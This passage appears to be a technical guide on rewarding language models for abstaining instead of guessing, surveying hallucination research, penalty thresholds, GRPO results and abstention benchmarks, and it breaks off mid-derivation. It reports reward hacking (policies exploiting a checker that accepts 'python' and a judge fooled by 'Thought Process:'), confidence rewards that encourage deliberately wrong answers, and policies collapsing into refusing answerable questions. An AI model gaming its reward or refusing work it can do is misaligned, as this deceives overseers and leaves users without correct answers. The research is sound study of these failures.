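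How much a checker's error harms training depends on whether the policy can learn to cause it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study of maths training, inverting the rewards for 40% of questions lowered final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%, though another model collapsed with 30% inverted. In another study, the checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". The policy learned to use the word, and its accuracy on arithmetic was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct.

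A judge added to check whether responses answer the request can also be exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a judge that tended to approve any response that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Developers should therefore test such a judge on empty responses and stock openings before training, and keep some checks for exploits out of the reward.

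## Scoring the choice between answering and abstaining

Both `null` and an invented date in a due-date field pass every format check. A grader for "answer only when certain" therefore has to assign separate scores to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Suppose the developer grades the invoice assistant's due dates against the company's payment records. The records show when the invoice fell due even where the email says only "Payment terms as usual".

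### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a date has probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. If one response in a group of sixteen guesses the right date and the other fifteen return `null`, GRPO gives the guess an advantage of +3.87 and each `null` an advantage of −0.26.

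Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain. They argue that this causes hallucinations (plausible false statements) to persist after training. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

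The paper also explains why errors arise before any of this grading. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This analysis extends an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) criticizes that framework for having no separate notion of truth, because a "fact" there is any statement that the source documents could contain. The 2025 paper does separate valid statements from errors, though it assumes that the training text contains no errors. The scoring argument doesn't depend on any of this, because it uses only the probability that an answer is right.

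### The threshold behind a penalty

Now let a wrong answer lose $\lambda$ points, while a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. Answering earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The last two columns show the average score for returning a date that has a 70% or an 85% chance of being right.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | 70% chance | 85% chance |
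|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | −0.65 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2.00 | −0.50 |

The accounts department can work out λ from the time its clerks spend filling in and correcting dates. Suppose a clerk needs 2 minutes to fill in a blank date and 11 minutes to trace and correct a wrong one. Compared with a blank, a correct date saves 2 minutes and a wrong one adds 9, so λ is 9/2, or 4.5. If a wrong date took 20 minutes to trace and correct, λ would be 9.

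This reasoning is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* dealt with pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Under Chow's rule, the system rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold, which depends on the relative penalties for errors and rejections.

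Some developers fix the scores for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and vary the score for abstaining, $r$. Answering then earns $2p - 1$ on average, so it pays when

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

The threshold is 0.25 for $r = -0.5$ (λ = 1/3), 0.50 for $r = 0$ (λ = 1) and 0.75 for $r = 0.5$ (λ = 3). Under GRPO, the two ways of writing the reward produce identical advantages.

The assistant has no direct access to $p$, but each group of responses gives a rough estimate of it. Suppose that out of eight responses to one email, three give the right date, two give a wrong one and three are blank. With λ = 1 the mean score is 0.125, so a blank scores below average and training makes it less likely. With λ = 4.5 the mean is −0.75, so training makes a blank more likely. Over thousands of such groups, the policy can learn which kinds of email to leave blank.

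*TIAR* (2026) objects that $r = 0$ fixes the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. It proposes an abstention score that is 1 when every attempt at a question fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. But answering also scores 0 on average when half the attempts succeed, so the threshold stays at 0.5 and only the strength of the incentive changes. A fixed threshold is appropriate anyway if a wrong date does the same harm whether the email was easy or hard.

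### Writing the threshold into the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for wrong answers, which is the formula above solved for λ. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. (For 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. A model could in principle adapt to a stated penalty, but if the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best for every value. They admit that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies too much between applications for a general benchmark, though such a penalty is easier to set for a developer with one application.

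Stating the penalty for wrong answers has had little effect on existing models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions in grade-school maths, medicine and science. The prompts allowed abstention and stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, so at the highest penalty they would have scored far higher by abstaining on every question.

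Kalai and colleagues could reply that these models had learned from tests without penalties. That explanation fits less well with another experiment, in which Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on maths problems with a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across separate models that were each trained with a single penalty. When developers know how harmful wrong answers are compared with abstentions in their application, fixing λ during training is the safer choice.

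Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories don't account for how serious an error is. A due date that is wrong by a day loses as many points as one wrong by a year. They also don't test whether rescoring benchmarks would make newly trained models hallucinate less. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) adds the "dynamical caveat" that training can collapse into refusing everything even when the scoring rule is sound.

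### Three scores in training

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of such a reward in *TruthRL*. They used GRPO to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. In the main setting, the prompt included text from up to 50 web pages, and a 70-billion-parameter language model judged the answers. The table shows the CRAG results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Tuning is an earlier method that fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" for questions it had been unable to answer.

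| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| GRPO, −1 for wrong answers and abstentions | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, three scores | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The three-score reward lowered the rate of correct answers by 3.7 points and the rate of wrong answers by 20.1 points compared with the two-score reward. On the questions that almost no method could answer, the policy trained with the three-score reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while some other methods hallucinated on nearly all of them.

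The trade was less favourable when the models had to answer from memory. Averaged over four question sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers fell too, from 22.7% to 18.6%. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, R-Tuning did slightly better on two of the four sets. A policy trained with a rule-based checker instead of the judge abstained on nearly every question.

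Wei and colleagues expected to improve on the plain three-score reward by measuring what the model knew. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was correct. On unknown questions, the modified reward gave +1 for abstaining and −1 for anything else. They define truthfulness as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and on CRAG it was lower with the modified reward (32.7) than with the plain one (37.2).

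They attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the policy's knowledge changed. As they describe it, the reward would even penalize a policy for correctly answering an "unknown" question whose answer it had since learned. But with the two-score reward, the same labels raised truthfulness from 20.8 to 27.4, presumably because nothing else in that reward favoured abstention.

Rewarding good reasoning didn't help either. Wei and colleagues tried multiplying the original reward by a factor for reasoning quality, adding a reasoning score to it, and scaling the reward for correct answers by that score. Truthfulness scores were 37.0, 36.1 and 35.6, respectively. The differences are too small to show that these additions did harm, but the results give developers no reason to build them.

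Training on the policy's latest responses seems important. Direct preference optimization, which learns from a stored set of better and worse responses, left 43.7% of answers wrong. Refreshing the stored responses between rounds raised truthfulness to 28.0 by the third round, but truthfulness fell to 19.0 in the fourth.

### How far the abstention score moves a policy

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied the abstention score for two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance-exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. They credit the three-score idea to Godin and colleagues, who used it for question answering in 2019. The table combines the MedMCQA results with those from a similar test by Wei and colleagues on CRAG.

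| Model and questions | Abstention score $r$ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| | 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| | 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |
| Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
| | −0.25 | 0.38 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| | 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
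| Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| | −0.25 | 0.38 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| | 0 | 0.50 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| | 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the best score $r$ for abstaining is 0, but their measure of truthfulness is the same as the average reward with $r = 0$, which gave that setting an advantage. If the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a correct one, the policy trained with $r = 0.5$ scores 3.1 points per hundred questions, compared with −1.6 for the policy trained with $r = 0$.

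The MedMCQA results fit the threshold formula fairly well. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so with $r = -0.5$ guessing scores no worse on average than abstaining, and neither model abstained. Granite got only 46.8% right before training, so once the threshold rose to 0.50, abstaining scored better than answering a typical question, and its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78%. Qwen started at 67.5% and changed more gradually. Because the same reward can make one model slightly more cautious and another abstain on most questions, a developer should measure the starting model's accuracy before choosing $r$. Jha and colleagues tested on only around 100 questions, so the percentages are uncertain by up to about ten points.

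In a larger experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with different values of λ on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the policy answered nearly every puzzle and got 84% right. With λ = 1, it was right on 95% of the puzzles it answered, and with λ = 10, on more than 99%. It mostly left the hard puzzles blank. With λ = 20, it refused every puzzle. The threshold for λ = 1 is 50%, but it applies to each puzzle separately, so average accuracy on the answered puzzles can be much higher.

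They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition maths. The last two columns of the next table, calculated from the reported rates, show the points scored per hundred problems when each wrong answer loses 1 or 10 points.

| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Points if errors cost 1 | Points if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63 | 2.8 | 60 | 35 |

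A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced correct answers by only one point. The stricter penalty reduced correct answers by about 25 more points, which is worthwhile only if errors are especially harmful. The policy trained with the matching λ scored best for three of the five penalties tested, and neighbouring policies were close for the other two.

An application can undo some of this caution by asking again whenever the policy abstains. On the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues sampled the λ = 1 policy up to 64 times until it gave an answer. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while wrong ones rose from about 3% to 7%. This raises the score if each wrong answer loses 1 point, but if each loses 9, the score falls from about 51 points per hundred puzzles to 30. An invoice assistant that samples several responses therefore shouldn't simply keep the first one that gives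 a date.

### Policies that never try abstaining

Reinforcement learning can strengthen abstention only if the policy sometimes abstains. Before training, Granite chose "I don't know" for 6.6% of questions on MedMCQA, where it was a listed option. On Hendrycks Math, where Granite had to write its own answer, it abstained on 0.03% of questions, although the prompt told it to answer only if certain. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. After training with $r = -0.25$, the policy got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained.

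Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on a set of answers in which they had replaced a random 30% with "I don't know". Reinforcement learning with $r = -0.5$ then produced 35% correct answers, 26% wrong ones and 39% abstentions. They describe this as a large cut in errors for a small loss of accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the method gave 31 percentage points fewer correct answers and only 8 points fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is nearly four times as bad as a correct answer is good. Accuracy on the questions the model did answer was also lower, at 57% instead of 66%, so it was hardly abstaining on the right questions.

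Choosing the "I don't know" examples from questions the model had got wrong, as R-Tuning does, worked even worse, with 21.3% correct and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues blame the high abstention rate after fine-tuning, about 60%. They suggest a rate of 20 to 30% for this method and 10 to 20% for random replacement, but didn't test either range. A developer of an invoice assistant could avoid the problem by including `null` in the schema and in a few worked examples in the prompt, then counting how often the starting model uses it.

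If the training data show which questions have an answer, a developer can penalise abstention only on those questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that without such a penalty, the policy refused many answerable questions and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 worked better than one of 0.5. For invoices, the penalty would apply when the model returns `null` for a date that the email states outright.

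### Frontier models on a test that penalises errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, apply the +1, −1, 0 rule to 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models work from memory, without search tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

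with partly correct answers counting as 0, like abstentions. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A program that abstained on every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but it answered wrongly on 81% of the questions it didn't get right, a share that Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate.

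Scores have risen much higher since then, partly because models' factual knowledge has improved. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* reports an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, which works out to a score of about 20. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of only 36%.

The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score implies that about 22% of its answers to the full question set were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it answered roughly 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. With λ = 9 instead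 of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. Because the ranking depends heavily on λ, a company choosing a model should recalculate it with a λ that reflects how harmful wrong answers are in its own use.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it ranks outside the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. That rate still shows that a current model can abstain reliably when told to, which the 11 models Mohamadi and colleagues tested did not do. Reading a date from an email is a different task from recalling a fact, so a developer would have to test either Gemini model on invoices.

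Some mainstream rankings now give credit for abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues recommended. According to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*, Artificial Analysis's general ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. Artificial Analysis also has a separate index for models that make decisions, which uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and adds an option to decline. Humanity's Last Exam was one of the nine benchmarks that had given no credit for "I don't know".

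## Defining and checking "certain"

With an error penalty of 4.5, a due date is worth stating only if its probability of being right, $p$, is above 0.82. A grader can't determine $p$ from a single response, even when the payment records show whether the date is right, so it has to estimate $p$ from many responses or use a substitute.

The three-score reward avoids the problem by averaging over thousands of emails. Developers still want an estimate for individual emails, for example to label training data or to check whether the policy leaves the right fields blank.

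### Four substitutes

One substitute is agreement, which the developer measures by sampling several responses to the same email and counting how often the most common date appears. Agreement often goes with accuracy because guesses tend to scatter, but it measures how concentrated the policy's output is. Suppose the email says "Payment terms as usual", the supplier's contract makes the invoice due on 15 May, and the policy usually defaults to the end of the following month. Out of sixteen responses, fifteen give 30 April and one gives `null`. Agreement is 94%, well above the threshold, but every date is wrong. A developer who used 94% as $p$ would expect an average of 0.66 points per answer, when each of these dates actually scores −4.5.

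Reinforcement learning can also raise agreement without raising accuracy, because it makes high-scoring responses more frequent. Answers with 94% agreement may therefore be correct less often after training than before.

A developer can instead ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this percentage as text, and it may not match how often the model is right. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models overstated their confidence, both before and after reinforcement learning. The paper also shows that some rewards for stated confidence give a policy an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

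P(True) is the probability a model assigns to the word "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true or false. Measuring it requires access to the model's token probabilities. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kadavath and others in which these probabilities became more reliable as models grew. But the model checks its answer with the same knowledge that produced it. If it answered 30 April because it assumes that invoices fall due at the end of the following month, it will probably approve that date.

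Only a label based on past success uses the correct answer, so it is the only substitute that would reliably catch the mistake about 30 April. However, it can still treat a lucky guess as knowledge. In the TruthRL experiments, one correct answer among 256 samples was enough for a question to count as known. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time has a 92% chance of meeting that threshold.

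R-Tuning compares the model's answer to each training question with the reference answer. It adds "I am sure" to the training example if they match and "I am unsure" if they don't. A model that guesses at random among four options gets "I am sure" on about a quarter of the questions. A model that is right on 70% of similar questions gets "I am unsure" on the other 30%, although it may be equally confident about all of them.

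Labels based on past success also go out of date, as they did in the TruthRL experiments. Refreshing 256 samples for each of 10,000 questions requires generating 2.56 million responses. The groups of responses that GRPO already samples are always current, but a success rate estimated from sixteen responses has a standard error of ten percentage points when the true rate is 80%.

### Three reasons for a blank field

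"Answer only when certain" covers at least three situations in which the right output is `null`. When the email says "Payment terms as usual", a due date exists, but the policy hasn't seen the contract that contains it. Another email might list two deliveries with different due dates while the prompt asks for only one date, so the question doesn't specify which delivery it means. In a third email, the supplier might confirm that the company has already paid, which makes the question's premise false. The clerk has to look up the contract in the first case and choose a delivery in the second, but doesn't have to do anything in the third.

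The label for whether the policy lacks a fact can change during training, because it depends on the policy. A person only has to label incomplete questions and false premises once, since those labels depend only on the prompt and the email.

AbstentionBench mostly tests unanswerable questions of this more stable kind. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 such questions and sorts them into six groups. In five groups, the question itself is the problem: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer is subjective, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intention is unclear. The sixth contains questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training. The benchmark hardly tests ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues created unanswerable versions of some maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

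AbstentionBench tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1. The share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained ranged from nearly 100% on one dataset to nearly zero on another, and increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped.

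Kirichenko and colleagues also compared versions of Tülu 3 from successive training stages. Abstention fell after reinforcement learning on maths and on instructions that code can check. A developer who trains only for JSON, which code can also check, should therefore measure abstention before and after training.

### Newer models

Later work found the same weakness in newer reasoning models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on AbstentionBench questions and on school maths problems with one quantity removed. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models abstained less reliably than 83 human participants. The gap between answering and abstaining was also larger than in the corresponding models without reasoning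 training.

The reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on, sometimes making up a plausible number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four models with a reward that penalises this extra reasoning:

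$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that a judge identifies as mentioning missing information. If the policy first mentions the missing information in sentence 5 of 20 and correctly abstains, its reward is 0.625. If it stops after sentence 6 and abstains, its reward is 0.92. The policy could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing information later, but in practice its reasoning became shorter.

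Abstention improved, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points. Rewarding $a$ alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by about two points, so the extra term seems useful mainly for shortening the reasoning.

Abstention rates differ widely among the latest commercial models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. A model may be right to abstain even when the correct answer is listed, because it may not know which option is correct. But a high abstention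 rate alone is poor evidence that a model abstains on the right questions.

### Rewards based on whether the question has an answer

Three studies from 2026 trained policies on both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* also rewards the policy for naming what is missing. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used questions about facts that change over time, such as who was married to whom in a given year. *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models* (Rajapakse and de Rijke, 2026) trained a model to answer from retrieved documents and to write "NO-RES" when they don't contain the evidence.

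The table gives the main scores, without the rewards for format and style. In Rajapakse and de Rijke's study, $\phi$ rises from 3 to 7 during training.

| Response | *Abstain-R1* | Zhou and colleagues | Rajapakse and de Rijke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 1 | 2 | $+\phi$ |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 0 | 0, plus credit for shared words | $-\phi$ |
| Answerable, abstains | −1 | 0 | $-\phi$ |
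| Unanswerable, abstains | 0.3, or 1 if it names the gap | 1 | $+\phi$ |
| Unanswerable, answers anyway | 0 | 0 | $-\phi$ |

None of these rewards favours abstaining when a question is answerable but the policy can't answer it correctly. *Abstain-R1* even scores a wrong guess above an abstention in that case. These rewards train the policy to recognise unanswerable questions, which is only part of answering when certain. That part may be enough for the invoice assistant if the rule is to state only what the email supports.

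### Naming what is missing

One question used by *Abstain-R1* defines $x$ by an equation and asks for $x^2 + y$ without giving a value for $y$. Answering "I don't know" earns 0.3 points. Adding that $y$ is undefined earns the other 0.7 if a three-billion-parameter judge model classifies the explanation as matching a reference.

This extra credit lowers how likely a question must be to be unanswerable before abstaining scores higher on average than answering. If the policy gets half of all answerable questions right, that threshold is 60% when it can name the gap and 83% when it can't.

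The researchers first fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,600 worked examples, then used GRPO. All figures in the next table are percentages.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Starting model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
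| Fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| *Abstain-R1* | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| GRPO without credit for naming the gap | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Putting five examples in the prompt achieved most of the improvement in abstention without any training, so a developer should try that first. The credit for naming the gap added about five points to the last column. The researchers say the gains don't reduce accuracy on answerable questions, which is true relative to the starting model. However, the policy trained without unanswerable questions scored ten points higher on the answerable ones, so learning to abstain did lower accuracy there.

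The judge compares each explanation with only one reference, although a question may lack several pieces of information, so it may reject an explanation that a clerk would find useful. In an invoice application, the developer could replace free-text explanations with a field such as `missing_reason` that permits three values. Code could then compare the field's value directly with a label.

### Abstention that doesn't transfer

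One question in a study by Zhou and colleagues asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina in 1966–67. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, although the question has no correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked examples and then trained it with GRPO. The trained model's answers exactly matched the reference on 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better than the trained model on both sets.

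Abstention didn't reliably improve along with accuracy. Reinforcement learning increased correct abstentions on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the policy mostly stopped abstaining. When 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, the policy rarely abstained, and when 50% were, it abstained on everything.

Results on other data were worse. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the starting model abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, but also on 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier questions about time, it abstained on only 11 of the unanswerable ones.

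Rajapakse and de Rijke saw the opposite problem. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Wikipedia questions and made unanswerable versions by swapping the relevant documents for similar but unhelpful ones. An additional reward compared the relevance of the policy's reasoning with that of the documents:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \text{Rel}(q, r) - \max_{d} \text{Rel}(q, d)$$

where $q$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning, $d$ a document and Rel the score from a ranking model. The policy earns points only if its reasoning is more relevant than any single document, which is meant to encourage combining them. The table shows average percentages over four datasets.

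| Training | No evidence: abstained | Evidence present: right | Evidence present: abstained | Evidence plus distracting documents: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 43.3 | 9.9 | 17.0 |
| Without relevance reward | 94.6 | 48.5 | 35.9 | 46.9 |
| With relevance reward | 90.3 | 54.4 | 28.2 | 36.3 |

The relevance reward reduced needless abstentions but left them far more common than before training. Most of the increase came from datasets outside the training data. When the evidence was present, the abstention rate rose only from 7.5% to 8.8% on the Wikipedia questions, but from 9.2% to 54.6% on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require unstated steps of reasoning. Rajapakse and de Rijke consider some loss of coverage acceptable where errors are dangerous, but abstaining on more than half the questions is hard to justify when the documents contain what the model needs.

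The two studies suggest that a policy can learn when to abstain on one kind of question without learning a general rule. An assistant trained on emails from one group of suppliers therefore needs to be tested on emails from others, with separate counts of how often it answers when it should abstain and how often it abstains when it should answer.

### Hedges, wordings and missing answers

A grader also has to recognise an abstention. "I'm not certain, but probably 30 April" could count as an answer or as an abstention, and published instructions for judges differ. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on physics questions about videos, counts a hedged response as an answer if it commits to one. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) also counts "Most likely red" as an answer. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) counts high uncertainty or stated assumptions as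 abstention, and AbstentionBench's definition also includes caveats.

With λ = 4.5, if the hedged date is wrong, it scores −4.5 under the first definition and 0 under the second. The second definition therefore lets a policy state doubtful dates without penalty, as long as it adds a caveat. A JSON schema largely removes this ambiguity, since `due_date` contains either a date or `null`, but the ambiguity returns if the schema includes a free-text field for comments.

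A model can abstain in many different words. Code that searches for "I don't know" misses "The email gives no due date". *Abstain-R1* and Rajapakse and de Rijke require a fixed phrase, which is easy to check, though Rajapakse and de Rijke acknowledge that this may not work in open conversation. A judge can recognise other wordings but makes mistakes. The AbstentionBench judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If it mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, true abstention rates of 10% and 50% would be measured as about 20% and 50%, reducing a 40-point difference between two models to about 30 points.

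The reference list can also be incomplete, so that the grader rejects some correct answers. Let $m$ be the share of correct answers that it rejects. Answering then pays only when

$$p(1-m) > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $m$ = 10% and λ = 4.5, the policy needs a 91% chance of being right, instead of 82%, for answering to score better on average than abstaining. With λ = 9, even a policy that is always right gains nothing on average by answering. A strict penalty therefore requires an accurate list of accepted answers.

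Looser matching also causes errors. When Zhou and colleagues replaced exact matching in the reward with a measure of similar meaning, exact matches on the easier test questions fell from 43.4% to 34.4%. They suspect the measure rewarded plausible wrong answers. Converting dates and amounts to a standard form before comparing them exactly avoids this problem.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

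A developer might add a general reward model to keep the responses helpful, as Rajapakse and de Rijke did, but it may work against the abstention grader. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave negative scores to those that expressed doubt. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models scored the same response higher when it ended with a higher confidence number.

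More recent reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model on a standard benchmark. They reasoned that a model able to judge the answers should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally a direct wrong one. All five instead preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Starting the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer by 22.6% on average.

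Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference as a direction $u$ of length 1. Before the model computes its score, they remove the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $u$:

$$h' = h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

After this change, the models preferred direct wording when they had identified the correct answer and hedged wording when they had not. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

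A similar correction for explicit labels such as "confidence: high" worked less consistently. It raised the correlation between the preferred confidence label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but, at the same strength, lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, so a developer would have to tune the correction for each model. Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy against the corrected scores. Before combining a general reward model with an abstention grader, a developer can have the reward model score `null` and an invented date for the same email, and check how often the invented date scores higher.

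## Why training can end in blanket refusal, and how a confidence report avoids it

Some policies trained with a penalty for wrong answers stopped answering altogether, as Granite did on the medical questions. Refusing is correct when a question falls below the threshold, but Granite had answered nearly half of them correctly before training, so it probably knew some of the answers well. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can make a policy refuse even questions it would get right.

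### The drift towards refusal

Suppose the invoice assistant first decides whether to give a due date and then which date to give. Let $a$ be its answer rate, the probability that it gives a date, and write $a = \sigma(v)$, where training adjusts the number $v$. If the date is right with probability $p$, answering earns $m = p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average. Training with a KL anchor of strength $\beta$ then changes $v$ at the rate

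$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[\,m + \beta\,(v_0 - v)\,\bigr]$$

where $v_0$ is the starting model's value. The reward pushes $v$ up if answering pays and down if it doesn't, while the anchor pulls it back towards $v_0$.

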